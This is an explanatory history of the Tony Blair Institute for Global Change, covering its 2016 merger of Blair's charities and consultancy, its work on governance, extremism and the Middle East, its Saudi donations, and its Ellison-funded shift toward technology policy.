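# The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change: its founding in 2016 and its turn to technology policy

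## How Blair merged his organisations into one institute in 2016

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit company in London that advises governments and publishes policy papers. Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, registered it on 1 December 2016. Over the following year it absorbed most of what he had built since leaving office: two charities, a peace effort in the Middle East, and the staff and reserves of a consultancy business. TBI is now best known for its advice on technology and artificial intelligence, but Blair mentioned neither subject in his statements launching it.

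### What Blair set up after 2007

On the day Blair left Downing Street, he was named Representative of the Quartet, the group through which the United Nations, the United States, the European Union and Russia jointly mediate between Israel and the Palestinians, according to UN News' *Former UK leader Tony Blair named new Quartet Representative*. His task was to help the Palestinians build the institutions and economy of a future state, and he held the post for eight years. When he stepped down in 2015, the Quartet praised his efforts for economic growth and daily life in the West Bank and Gaza, according to UN News' *Middle East Quartet representative Tony Blair is stepping down*. Reuters, in *Middle East envoy no more, Britain's Blair pushes regional peace* (2015), judged that Israelis and Palestinians had broken virtually no new ground in that time. These assessments can both be right,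 since the Quartet was praising economic work and Reuters was judging the diplomacy.

Less than six months later, Blair returned to Jerusalem, now as a private citizen, to launch what he called the Initiative for the Middle East. AFP's *Tony Blair Launches Middle East Peace Initiative* describes its aims as major change in Gaza and a political process within the framework of the Arab peace initiative, the Arab states' 2002 offer of normal relations with Israel in return for a Palestinian state and withdrawal from occupied land. He wanted to bring the Arab governments into a process that had so far relied on Israelis, Palestinians and American mediators.

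The largest of his charities was the Africa Governance Initiative (AGI), which began work in Sierra Leone and Rwanda in 2008. AGI's chief executive explained in the Tony Blair Institute's *Five Years Supporting Effective Governance* (2013) that its founders believed governments find it harder to carry out a policy than to choose one. AGI therefore placed small teams beside officials at the centre of government, where they worked daily on planning, setting priorities and checking performance. Blair dealt with the president, one leader to another. Kate Gross, AGI's first chief executive, said in Public Finance Focus' *More than aid* that the teams went only where a head of state had invited them and left the choice of priorities to the government.

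AGI's favourite example was free healthcare in Sierra Leone. Its chief executive admitted that AGI's work in the ministry had been failing until President Koroma announced that free care must start within six months. The deadline gave officials a reason to fix their systems, and by AGI's account access to care for women and young children tripled in the following year. Donors paid for the policy and Sierra Leonean officials ran it, so it is hard to tell how much AGI contributed. The charity later worked on the Ebola epidemic, and the Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Africa Governance Initiative* (2015) records a grant of $291,960 to strengthen Sierra Leone's coordination of its response. By May 2016 AGI was active in eight African countries, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Tony Blair visits East Africa* (2016). Blair was already writing by then that the digital revolution offered poorer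 countries a chance to leap forward, an early sign of the interest in technology that later dominated the institute's work.

The Tony Blair Faith Foundation, a charity dating from 2008, started with interfaith relations and education. It later took up research on religious extremism through a unit called the Centre on Religion and Geopolitics. This was a growing organisation when Blair merged it. Its income rose from £1.62m in the period to April 2013 to £4.44m in the fourteen months to February 2017, nearly all of it donations, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history The Tony Blair Faith Foundation*. (The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales.)

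### The business and its critics

Alongside the charities, Blair ran a consultancy, Tony Blair Associates, which advised foreign governments and large companies. It operated through two sets of companies and partnerships, named Windrush and Firerush. One of these, Windrush Ventures Limited, provided management services to Blair's enterprises and later supplied TBI's first money. In the year to March 2016, the company had 53 employees and made a pre-tax profit of £2.2m, according to Business Insider's *One of Tony Blair's companies got a £2 million bailout*.

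Outsiders could see only part of this business. *Blair's firm at centre of £8m tax puzzle* (Brady, 2012) reported that Windrush Ventures had taken in more than £12m in a year and had listed about £8m of its costs as "administrative expenditure" without further detail. Richard Murphy, an accountant who had analysed the structure, argued on his site Tax Research UK that Blair had used a limited partnership, a rare form, to keep much of his activity out of view.

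Critics also objected to Blair's choice of clients and to when he worked for them. Business Insider noted that his clients included the authoritarian government of Kazakhstan and oil companies. The Sunday Times alleged that he had a secret deal to help one of those companies, PetroSaudi, find business through his contacts. According to The Week's *Tony Blair quits as Middle East peace envoy after few wins*, Blair took on paying clients while he was also the Quartet's envoy, and he faced repeated complaints about conflicts of interest during his time in the region.

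Blair answered the criticism in his founding statement, the Tony Blair Institute's *Tony Blair Announcement on New Organisation* (2016). He called much of it inaccurate, without saying which parts, and said that he had needed the business to help pay for the growth of his other organisations. He conceded that the business left him open to the charge of "conflating private and public roles", and to criticism for working in controversial countries. His gift of the reserves to TBI supports the claim that business money paid for public work, at least at the end. The published accounts of such a structure could not show how much business money had gone to public work in the previous nine years.

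### From the staff email to the founding statement

The merger began as a reorganisation, which Blair announced in an email to his staff of about 200 on 20 September 2016 (Tony Blair Institute, *Tony Blair staff announcement*, 2016). He would close Tony Blair Associates, wind up Windrush and Firerush, give their reserves to the not-for-profit work and move everyone into shared premises. He would spend 80 per cent of his time on the not-for-profit work, unpaid, and keep "a small number of personal consultancies" for his income. These included one for the bank JPMorgan, according to a Financial Times report cited by Business Insider.

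In the same email, he reminded the staff that he had told them the previous December that he wanted to "bring everything under one roof". He therefore had the plan by December 2015, about six months before Britain voted to leave the European Union and almost a year before Donald Trump won the American presidency. He mentioned neither the referendum nor populism in the email.

By 1 December the plan had acquired a political purpose, and Blair now gave two reasons for the merger. The first was that his organisations' work overlapped: extremism held back development, the conflict in the Middle East fed extremism, and governments in the Middle East needed the same kind of reform that AGI supported in Africa. The second was what he called the "political earthquakes" of Brexit and the American election, together with the rise of populist movements across Europe. He thought left-wing populists were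 hostile to business and right-wing populists to immigrants, but that both favoured isolationism and protectionism. He argued that his existing work all assumed an open attitude to globalisation and would count for little unless somebody had an answer to the populists.

Judging by the dates, the second reason seems to explain what Blair added better than it explains the merger, which he had wanted anyway. He added a fourth area of work to governance, religious extremism and the Middle East. This was a platform to develop policies for the political centre, with a policy unit to collect good ideas from other organisations and a network to connect like-minded people. The platform would work partly on Brexit, and Blair ruled out a return to front-line politics.

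"This is not a think tank," Blair wrote, adding that there were enough of those. He intended it to serve working politicians in the way he would have wanted when he was in office. That intended audience set it apart from a think tank, but its work was less distinct. In the same statement, Blair promised that an organisation which had mainly run programmes would become "far more about thought leadership", and a policy unit with that brief does much of what a think tank does.

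Labour politicians were divided about whether Blair was the right person for the job. Rampen (2016) reported in *Tony Blair unveils not-for-profit institute* that some MPs, such as Ben Bradshaw, saw him as a practical voice for critics of a hard Brexit. Others thought that New Labour, the party as Blair had remade it, had missed many of the pressures on daily life that led people to vote Leave.

### A company with one member

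TBI is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members promise to pay a fixed and usually nominal sum if the company fails. Like shareholders, they can usually appoint and remove directors and amend the articles of association, the company's rulebook. TBI's only member is Blair. On the day of registration, the Tony Blair Institute (2016) announced that he would be "sole owner" and executive director, and that the articles gave him no salary. His title soon became executive chairman. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial statements year ending 31 December 2024* still describes him as the company's "sole subscribing member" and as unpaid.

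Blair can be called TBI's owner in the sense that he controls it, though he has no shares to sell and TBI undertook to reinvest any surplus. He was the only director for the first ten weeks, until three others joined on 13 February 2017, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for Tony Blair Institute*. The register also lists him as a person with significant control. Under the government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control*, a person can meet that test by holding more than a quarter of the votes or the right to appoint or remove most of the board.

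Blair's Faith Foundation, by contrast, was a charity, so the law obliged its trustees to act only in its interests. In August 2014 a former employee complained in a newspaper that Blair's closeness to the foundation was compromising its independence. The Charity Commission therefore met the trustees and examined how they made decisions. Its *Operational Case Report* (2015) cleared the foundation because Blair, as a patron, could attend trustees' meetings only as, in effect, a non-voting observer, and received the annual business plan for comment after the trustees had signed it off. At TBI he chairs the board and is the only member to whom the directors answer. The 2014 complaint would not apply to TBI, because nothing in its legal form requires independence from its founder.

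Being a company did not by itself prevent TBI from also being a charity. The Institute for Government, another London policy institute, is both a company limited by guarantee and a registered charity, according to its *2016-17 statutory accounts*. Neither Blair nor his office explained in the December statements why TBI would not be a charity as well. English law denies charitable status to bodies with political purposes, and a plan to supply the political centre with an agenda might have counted as such a purpose.

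The public also has access to different information about the two kinds of body. TBI must file annual accounts and the names of its directors and controller at Companies House, and it publishes its accounts on its website. A charity's regulator also keeps a public page on it. The Charity Commission's *The Tony Blair Governance Initiative*, AGI's entry under its formal name, divides the charity's income into donations, government grants, government contracts and other sources, and lists the countries where it worked. More important, the regulator can ask whether the people in charge are serving the charity or somebody else.

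### The first money and the transfer of 2017

Published sources give three different values for Blair's gift to TBI. In a statement on 1 December, his office said Windrush Ventures had reserves of "around £8m". A month later, it said the company had assets of £9.257m, the figure given in LabourList's *Tony Blair injects £9m into policy unit* (2017) and reported in other newspapers as "over £9m". TBI then recorded the gift as $8.8 million in its first accounts, summarised in its *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018).

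The last figure is in dollars. At roughly $1.25 to the pound, the rate around the turn of 2017, it comes to about £7m, less than either of the other two. The three figures most likely measure different things: an estimate of reserves, the assets on the company's books, and the amount left to hand over after debts and closing costs. Blair's spokesperson confirmed redundancies at the business, and TBI wrote of receiving "certain net assets", both of which fit this explanation. TBI's summary does not reconcile the figures, however, so this remains an inference.

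During 2017 TBI took over staff, activities and assets from AGI, the Faith Foundation and Windrush Ventures. The Initiative for the Middle East was not among them, nor among the three charities that Civil Society's *Tony Blair to shut business and donate £8m proceeds to charity* (2016) attributed to Blair, so it may never have had a separate body to merge. The Windrush transfer mattered more because Windrush, Blair's commercial arm, had run about 30 reform projects for governments outside Africa. The transfer made advice to governments a single line of work inside a not-for-profit company, whether or not the client had previously paid for it.

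The charities took longer to close. Blair had promised that TBI would use charitable funds only for the purposes donors had intended. AGI paid £1.73m in grants to institutions in the year to February 2018 and had no income afterwards, as one would expect of a charity passing its money to a successor. However, its entry on the charity register does not list a recipient. The Faith Foundation left the register in February 2019 and AGI in August 2023.

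In September 2018 TBI had 221 staff and worked in more than 30 countries, hardly more than Blair had claimed for the separate organisations two years earlier. It reported a turnover of $34.8 million for its first year, about four times Blair's gift. Its reserves at the end of 2017 were $5.8 million, less than he had given, so TBI had already spent part of the money on first-year costs, which included a new London office.

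## The first programme: governance, extremism, the Middle East and the political centre

For its first three years TBI worked in the four areas Blair had named at its launch. Governance was probably the largest. In 2018 governance work in Africa alone brought in $17.2 million of TBI's $45.2 million turnover, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2018* (2019). Nearly all the published results from this period come from TBI itself, and most of them count people trained or governments advised, which is easier than measuring whether the work had any effect.

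### Governance and the delivery unit

TBI built its advice to governments around the delivery unit, a small team at the centre of a government that tracks progress on the leader's priorities. The idea came from Blair's time as prime minister. By 1999 he was frustrated with how slowly public services were changing, and after the 2001 election he asked Michael Barber, an education adviser turned civil servant, to set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. *The Art of Delivery* (Clement, 2022) describes the unit as a team of about 40 people who worked mainly with the departments for education, health, transport and home affairs.

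The method starts with the leader picking a few priorities and setting a measurable goal for each. The unit then draws a trajectory, the path each figure should follow to its target, and collects data to compare with it. Every two to three months, Blair went through the targets one by one with the responsible minister, the department's top official and the Treasury. The data mattered because a minister who had missed a target had to explain it to the prime minister in person. Where a figure had fallen behind, the unit helped the department work out why. In a talk summarised by the Institute for Government, Barber also listed persistence among the method's defining features, because governments are always tempted to move on to something else.

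By the summer of 2005, Clement reports, the government had met its targets for accident and emergency waiting times and train punctuality but missed those for literacy, numeracy and road congestion. Spending on public services had been rising since 1998, so the unit can't take all the credit. Some critics also thought it encouraged a rigid culture of targets imposed from above.

AGI took the method to Africa, and TBI continued the work with 14 African governments. By the end of 2018 it had 77 people working on this, 12 of them in London. In its summary for 2017, TBI mentioned a Rwandan plan to bring electricity to 500,000 households by 2020 and four Ethiopian industrial parks meant to create 50,000 jobs. These figures are the governments' targets for projects TBI was working on, and don't measure the results.

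In Sierra Leone, President Koroma set up a delivery team in 2015 to run the country's recovery from Ebola, an $839 million programme with 148 initiatives. The team described its weekly routine in a presentation for the Blavatnik School of Government (2018) at Oxford. Ministries sent in progress reports by five o'clock on Tuesday. The team worked out which milestones they had hit or missed and which problems needed a higher-level decision. On Thursday afternoon it took these problems to a forum of ministers or the president, then followed up on what the forum had agreed. More than 1,300 local chiefs, together with civil society groups and research firms, checked the ministries' claims on the ground.

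School meals were the team's best example. In December 2016 the government sent schools money for meals, but it had no system yet for checking that it had arrived. The team's district staff contacted 1,043 schools and found that only 46 per cent had started feeding pupils, mostly because of trouble with bank transfers. By early March, after two months of chasing these problems, the share was 89 per cent, but the staff had contacted more than twice as many schools by then, so the two percentages describe different groups. The number of schools they knew to be serving meals rose from 479 to 2,043. Some of that increase must come from wider checking, and some transfers would presumably have gone through anyway.

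The same system also revealed problems. Chiefs reported on 95 boreholes that contractors should have finished by the end of December 2016. By mid-March 57 were complete, and 26 communities were dissatisfied. In one district the water authorities summoned the contractors and made them promise again to deliver. The team reported that 90 per cent of initiatives across the whole programme were more than half complete by November 2017, a rather lenient measure given that the programme was originally due to end that June.

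It is hard to say how much of this was TBI's doing. AGI had advisers inside Sierra Leone's government before Ebola struck, according to Smith (2015) in *AGI's transition and a return to Ebola's front lines*, and it had helped African governments set up delivery units. The team did not state in its presentation what TBI contributed. Koroma's office commissioned an independent evaluation, and the evaluators called the first phase an "overall success", according to *Message from Saidu Conton-Sesay*. They also heard from farmers that the government had supplied too little seed. But that phase ended in March 2016, before TBI existed.

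There is little evidence on whether delivery units in general work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Deliver Better* (2021) reports that no African president or prime minister had one in 2008, and that half of African governments did by 2021. This shows that leaders want delivery units, but not that the units work. In 2017 the Institute for Government found units in some 25 countries, but also that many governments had quietly closed theirs. Dunton's *New research* (2017) counted eight recent closures, including one in Tanzania. The Education Commission's *Deliberate Disrupters* (2023) found that more than 80 countries had tried delivery approaches, but that there was still little empirical evidence, especially from developing countries, that they improved education.

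The Institute for Government warned mainly that a unit loses its influence once the leader loses interest. AGI's own staff had made much the same point, writing for the research programme Effective States and Inclusive Development that a completed progress tracker was "just as useless as the countless white papers gathering dust" unless political authority stood behind it. If they were right, Blair's access to presidents mattered at least as much as the technique. Donors were willing to pay for the combination. In November 2019 the Gates Foundation committed about $3.5 million over 30 months for a unit in the president's office in Burkina Faso, according to its *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2019).

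### The argument about extremism

TBI's work on extremism, which it called Co-Existence, rested on the claim that ideology drove the violence. In his foreword to the institute's *Global Extremism Monitor* (2018), Blair argued that more than 120 violent Islamist groups shared an ideology that had been growing for decades, and that the violence would not end until that ideology was broken. Governments were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on security and only a small fraction of that on countering the ideas. Blair still considered security measures vital, and he also wanted better education and more capable states. His main new proposal was a global commitment by countries to root out religious prejudice from their schools.

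The Tony Blair Institute's *Violent Islamist Extremism* (2018) tested whether the groups shared an ideology by comparing statements from 25 of them with six themes of Salafi-jihadism, the doctrine of al-Qaeda and ISIS. It reported that all 25 wanted to restore Islamic government and wage war on the perceived enemies of Islam, and that 72 per cent subscribed to all six themes. This is decent evidence that the groups think alike, but much weaker evidence that the ideology causes the violence, because the study looked only at groups that were already violent.

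The institute's figures are also consistent with blaming civil war and the collapse of government for the deaths. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) reported that 97 per cent of the deaths were in ten countries. Five of those ten were among the most fragile states in the world. In 2018, after ISIS had lost most of its territory, deaths fell by almost half worldwide and by 79 per cent in Iraq, according to TBI's *Global Extremism Monitor* (2020). Military defeat evidently reduced deaths a great deal, at least in the short run. TBI responded that ISIS had gone back to being an insurgency and that its ideology was intact.

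### Counting 84,023 deaths

TBI's best-known finding was that at least 84,023 people in 66 countries died in 2017 because of violent Islamist extremism. Researchers gathered reports from more than 400 English-language news sources, checked them against some 700 other documents and existing databases, and coded each incident by date, place, method and victims. They counted operations against the extremists as well as attacks by them. Of the 27,092 incidents, only 7,841 were extremist attacks, which took place in 48 countries.

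More than half of the dead, 48,164 people, were extremists. Another 21,923 were civilians, of whom 6,310 died in attacks that deliberately targeted civilians. The other 15,613 died in other violence by extremists or in efforts to fight them, and TBI did not separate the two. The total is therefore closer to a death toll for the wars involving Islamist groups than to a count of those groups' victims. Blair nevertheless wrote in his foreword of "an ideology that killed more than 84,000 people". *Extremist groups killed 84,000 in 2017, says Tony Blair* (McElroy, 2018) also attributed all the deaths to extremist groups in its headline, although the article gave the breakdown.

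A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2017* (2017) records 25,673 deaths from terrorism of every kind in 2016, and its *Global Terrorism Index 2018* (2018) reports a 27 per cent fall the following year. That makes roughly 18,700 deaths in 2017, less than a quarter of TBI's figure.

TBI's words "at least" also deserve some caution, because the death toll could be too high as well as too low. The researchers relied on English-language news, so they probably missed deaths in places that few English-speaking reporters cover. But they acknowledged that armies exaggerate the number of militants they kill, and militants were the largest group in the total. Where no report named the attackers, the researchers sometimes inferred who they were from the location. They later revised their data, and the 2020 edition gives 7,697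 attacks for 2017, about 2 per cent fewer than the original.

### Schools, mentors and religious leaders

TBI ran three programmes aimed at the ideas behind extremism. The largest was Generation Global, which came from the Faith Foundation and connected pupils aged 12 to 17 in different countries through videoconferences and written discussions. TBI said it reached more than 73,000 pupils in 2017 and 109,000 in 2018. Compass matched young women in East London with volunteer mentors, supporting 98 women in its pilot year and 144 the year after. Supporting Leaders trained Muslim and Christian leaders in Nigeria to answer extremist preaching.

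For that last programme, TBI reported that 65 leaders had trained another 91 in 2017, a total of 156. For 2018 it reported training 156 religious leaders. The matching totals may be a coincidence, or the two summaries may describe the same people. The figures in these summaries are for attendance. A teenager can enjoy a videoconference with a class in Jordan without becoming less likely to join an extremist group. Very few of those teenagers would have joined one anyway, so detecting an effect would require a large, long study.

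### The Middle East and the Saudi money

In the Middle East, TBI promoted what it called a regional approach to peace. Its team in Israel encouraged trade and diplomatic contact between Israel and the Arab states, in the hope that better relations would help bring about negotiations on a Palestinian state. Under the Arab peace initiative of 2002, by contrast, the Palestinian state was to come first.

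In 2020 Israel signed the Abraham Accords with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI)'s *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2019* (2021) presents the accords as the culmination of progress in the field where TBI's team had been working, and mentions that Blair advised and mediated between leaders. TBI did not claim to have brokered the accords, and its summary gives no details that would let an outsider judge TBI's role. The accords fulfilled the first half of the regional approach but did not produce a Palestinian state.

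TBI's staff in the region also worked for Saudi Arabia, which led to the institute's first serious dispute over money. In July 2018 the Telegraph reported that TBI had received $10 million that January for advising on the Saudi reform programme, and more than $12 million in total, according to Middle East Eye's *Blair advising Saudis under $12m deal with his institute*. The payment came from Media Investment, a company registered in Guernsey and owned by a Saudi media group. TBI had not mentioned the money on its website, where it had published a post praising Saudi Arabia and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman.

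Blair's spokesman confirmed a donation from Media Investment and said that TBI was supporting the Saudi programme of change. He did not say what Blair had discussed with the Saudi government or royal family about funding. TBI defended the donation by saying that the money was "not a payment to Tony Blair personally" and all went to support the work, as Daily Sabah (2018) reported. Blair's office added that the institute had no duty to disclose its donors. Two months later, TBI's first accounts showed that it had received millions of dollars in Saudi donations, according to The New Arab's *Tony Blair Foundation confirms receiving millions in Saudi donations*.

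The defence addressed the suspicion that Blair was enriching himself, which was natural given his earlier consultancy, but not the money's effect on TBI. The $10 million was more than a fifth of the institute's turnover for a year. That gave TBI an obvious reason to speak well of the country that provided it, and readers of its website had no way of knowing about the funding.

That October, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Mohammed bin Salman denied any involvement. The London Economic reported that Blair's spokesman later confirmed TBI had continued the work. TBI also continued to receive Saudi money, according to the Morning Star's *Tony Blair’s institute continued to advise and receive money from Saudi Arabia*.

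### Renewing the Centre

Renewing the Centre, Blair's answer to populism, consisted mostly of papers. In 2017 TBI published what it called a progressive platform for immigration, a new agenda for housing, and proposals for reviving liberal democracy and combating populism. In 2018 it published a defence of liberal values and a paper on managing migration by "rules, not prejudice". Blair spoke on the same theme at a democracy summit in Copenhagen.

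TBI chose subjects such as housing because it thought populists were exploiting real problems, including falling living standards and worries about crime and integration, and that centrist politicians would win voters back by offering practical solutions. TBI's summaries for these years list the publications but not any party or government that adopted their proposals. This is common for policy papers, whose influence is hard to trace, but this platform was supposed to serve politicians directly.

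### What became of the four areas

TBI reorganised in 2019 and divided the four areas between its advisory and policy work. Governance and the Middle East became part of Government Advisory, the arm that places teams inside governments. Renewing the Centre moved to the policy side, where it concentrated on Britain. Extremism research also moved there and became the Extremism Policy Unit, which studied the far right as well as Islamist groups and advised on reintegrating former fighters.

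TBI's yearly summaries cover extremism up to 2021, but the 2022 summary has no section on it. It is unclear whether TBI closed the unit or moved its staff to other work. It is also unclear what later happened to Compass and Supporting Leaders.

In February 2025 the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs school programmes in more than 160 countries, acquired Generation Global from TBI after a two-year partnership. Blair said the IB would be "a perfect home" for the programme, which by then had reached over 600,000 young people, according to Generation Global (2025). TBI had already claimed more than 500,000 by 2018. Unless the counting method changed, the programme had added only about as many pupils in six years as it had once reached in one, so a new owner with a network of 6,000 schools could help it reach many more. In May 2026 Generation Global announced an agreement with Rwanda's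 education ministry to expand the programme in the country's schools.

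## How technology became the central theme, 2017 to 2022

TBI published on technology from its first year and had a team for it by 2019. Its turn to technology is usually dated to 2021, which fits the growth of this work better than its beginning. That year Larry Ellison, the founder of the American software company Oracle, began giving the institute tens of millions of dollars a year, and Blair wrote an essay for the New Statesman about technology and the future of the left. The order of these events is some of the best evidence about why TBI turned to technology.

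### From one paper to a team

TBI published its first technology paper in 2017 and followed it in 2018 with a paper on regulation, which it called a "new deal for big tech". In its summary for 2018, TBI described the aim as securing the benefits of new technologies while protecting the freedom to innovate. It filed the paper under Renewing the Centre, next to its work on migration and liberal values, so technology was still one policy problem among several. Technology came last in TBI's list of general aims for that year, after poverty, living standards, tolerance, peace and progressive policies.

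The strategic review of 2019 gave TBI a single mission, to equip leaders and governments to create "open, inclusive and prosperous societies in a globalised world". The mission did not mention technology, but in the same year TBI set up a Technology and Public Policy team, which joined British policy and extremism as one of the three parts of its policy work. TBI compared current technological change, which it calls the tech revolution, to the Industrial Revolution. It thought that the people making new technology and the people making policy about it were "often planets apart", and it wanted the team to bring them together. In a summary published in January 2021, TBI predicted that the politicians who mastered this revolution "should own the foreseeable political future". The summary's confident tone may owe something to the first year of the pandemic.

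Government Advisory had changed much less by then. TBI still described its work in Africa as economic reform, investment, infrastructure and public services. The nearest thing to a technology programme was the Israel team's effort to introduce Israeli farming technology to African governments.

### The pandemic and the Oracle health records

In March 2020 TBI turned all its resources to Covid-19. The technology team worked on contact tracing and on sharing data to track the virus, and argued in the title of one paper that some loss of privacy was "a price worth paying". It also wrote about "reimagining a tech-enabled state", according to TBI's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2020*. TBI later used a similar phrase, the Reimagined State, for its thesis that governments should rebuild themselves around AI and other digital technology.

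The bigger change was in TBI's advisory work. Oracle offered its Health Management System free to any country that wanted it, and TBI helped introduce it in Ghana, Rwanda and Senegal. The system runs on Oracle's cloud, so the data is stored on remote servers that clinics reach over the internet. Doctors and patients can use it to monitor symptoms and treatments, and health officials to manage tests and vaccinations. The three countries used it to create electronic records for vaccinations against yellow fever, HPV and Covid-19. They were to receive free access and support for ten years.

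TBI reported that in the first week, in late 2020, Ghana vaccinated 70,000 people against yellow fever and registered them. Rwanda recorded nearly 200,000 Covid-19 vaccinations in three days in March 2021, and more than 1,700 health centres in Senegal had registered by that autumn. These figures show that health workers quickly used the software on a large scale, but not how many of the vaccinations would have happened with paper records or whether the electronic records later improved anyone's care.

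This was TBI's first big technology project inside governments. It also tied TBI's advice to its donor Larry Ellison, because it used a product of Oracle, the company he founded. Ellison is the sole director of his personal foundation, the Larry Ellison Foundation, which is separate from Oracle. TBI wrote in January 2021 that its "long-standing partnership" with the foundation had enabled it to move fast. TBI said the project launched Tech for Development, its wider programme for linking governments with technology suppliers.

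### Growth in 2021 and 2022

By February 2021 TBI was advertising an "expanding tech policy programme", with events on health, climate, internet governance, regulation and technology for poorer countries. The post, TBI's *Tech policy* (2021), credited technology with making 2020 easier to survive, but also warned that the pandemic had exposed digital inequality and concentrated wealth and power.

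Blair's New Statesman essay appeared three months later, after Labour had done badly in that May's elections. He argued that the party needed to remake itself for the technological revolution. The essay brought the argument to a wider audience, but it could hardly have caused TBI's turn to technology, because the institute already had a technology team, an expanding policy programme and software running in three countries.

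In 2021 TBI opened offices in San Francisco, Accra and Singapore, and its headcount reached 440 by the end of the year. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2021* describe its work with other organisations connected to Ellison. It formed a consortium with the Ellison Institute for Transformative Medicine and scientists at Oxford to advise leaders on pandemics. It also worked with Oracle and Oxford University to support a service that analyses the genomes of viruses and other pathogens, free to laboratories in poorer countries.

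TBI renamed Tech for Development the Tomorrow Partnership in 2022. That year the programme worked on passport and medicine-delivery services in Kenya, digital vaccination passes in Senegal, and free wifi in schools, hospitals and markets in Malawi. The clearest measure of the change is the share of client countries to which TBI offered technology support, which rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to 84 per cent in 2022, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023). "Offered" is TBI's word, so the figure may include countries that took up little of the support. Even so, the rise was much sharper than any change between 2017 and 2020. By 2024 more than 90 per cent of TBI's 122 active projects involved technology, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports* (2025).

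### The accounts and Ellison's gifts

TBI's turnover barely changed between 2018 and 2020, then more than tripled in four years. The totals for 2020 to 2022 in the table below were calculated by adding up the yearly changes TBI published, and the Morning Star also gives $121 million for 2022. The 2024 accounts were still the latest in late September 2026, when Amin and Geoghegan (2026) cited them in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*. Dashes mark unknown figures.

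| Year | Turnover ($m) | Average staff | Grants from Ellison's foundation ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34.8 | – | – |
| 2018 | 45.2 | 213 | – |
| 2019 | 46.3 | 231 | – |
| 2020 | 45.5 | 267 | 10.0 (to TBI's American arm) |
| 2021 | 81.2 | 337 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | 121.2 | 514 | 44.0 |
| 2023 | 145.3 | – | 52.5 |
| 2024 | 161.3 | 786 | 70.0 |

The figures in the last column come mostly from databases of American tax filings. Times Higher Education's *US tech billionaire unveils University of Oxford scholars scheme* gives the figure for 2021. Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists the next three grants. Kindora dates each grant a year later than the table does, but the amounts fit the foundation's total spending for 2022 to 2024 in ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*.

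The grants for 2021 to 2023 add up to $129.5 million, consistent with the $130 million reported by two investigative newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, in Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*. TBI's turnover over the same three years was about $348 million. If TBI booked all of Ellison's money in those years, the money made up 37 per cent of its turnover. TBI also received about nine-tenths of everything the foundation spent on charity in that period.

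Ellison had also promised much more. The foundation's filing for 2022, in Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, has a second entry for TBI, of $271.9 million. The foundation spent only $45.2 million that year, so this must be a commitment for later years. Subtracting the 2023 grant leaves about $219 million, close to the $218 million that Agência Pública describes as pledged after 2023. If this is the same money, Ellison had promised it by the end of 2022, and it was nearly twice TBI's annual turnover at the time. *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, puts his gifts and pledges since 2021 at £257 million or more.

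No other recorded grant from these years is nearly as large. In November 2019 the Gates Foundation committed $4.5 million to TBI over 41 months, or about $1.3 million a year, for an agriculture unit in the Nigerian vice president's office. The foundation also funded other TBI projects.

### Conviction, demand or money

The early dates support the view that Blair turned to technology out of his own conviction. He was writing about the digital revolution in poorer countries in 2016, before TBI existed. The papers of 2017 and 2018 and the team of 2019 all came before Ellison's large gifts. In 2020 TBI was also working on a draft AI policy for Ethiopia, which proposed the country as a testing ground for self-driving cars. The investigators cite this draft as an example of advice out of touch with a country close to civil war, but it is also evidence that TBI's enthusiasm for AI predates the $33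 million. Even critics accept that Blair is sincere. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025), in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, wrote that anyone close to him would confirm his belief in AI's potential. On this view Ellison, like many donors, paid for work that the recipient already wanted to do.

Ellison's support began before 2021, though. He and Blair had known each other since at least 2003, when Ellison gave supplies to 40 specialist schools and they posed for photographs at Downing Street. Granted AI's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* records a $10 million grant in 2020 to the Tony Blair Foundation, TBI's fundraising arm in New York. But ProPublica's *The Tony Blair Foundation* lists that arm's total income for 2020 as $1.9 million. American charities generally count a firm pledge as income in the year the donor makes it, so Ellison probably committed the $10 million in 2019 or earlier.

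The American arm's income rose from $12.1 million in 2018 to $32.9 million in 2019. ProPublica's figures do not identify the donors. Impala's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* puts Ellison's total gifts to the arm at $25 million but does not date them. He may therefore have been a major donor in 2019, the year TBI set up its technology team. That would explain why TBI called the partnership "long-standing" in January 2021. It would also make the team weak evidence of Blair's independence from Ellison, and the papers of 2017 and 2018 better evidence.

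Blair's belief in technology also does not easily explain the pace of the change. As far as anyone can tell, it was about as firm in 2020 as in 2022, but in that time the share of client countries offered technology support rose from a fifth to more than four-fifths.

TBI attributed both the growth of its advisory work and its shift to technology to demand from client governments, mainly in health, farming, digital infrastructure, digital government and digital identity. This is plausible for 2020 and 2021, when health ministries had to vaccinate millions of people and track who had received which dose. The accounts for 2022 also support it. Excluding Ellison's grants, TBI's turnover rose 60 per cent, from about $48 million in 2021 to $77 million in 2022. According to the Morning Star, TBI made most of its 2022 income by advising foreign governments.

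TBI's turnover grew by $35.7 million in 2021, which TBI said largely reflected increased demand for its advisers. But Ellison's reported gift was $33 million, or 92 per cent of the increase, and the rest of TBI's turnover was almost flat. TBI's statement can still be true if governments wanted more advice and Ellison paid for it. In that case, though, we can learn little from the accounts about how much governments valued the advice, since they weren't paying for the extra work. It is also hard to judge how much governments value software that they get free for ten years.

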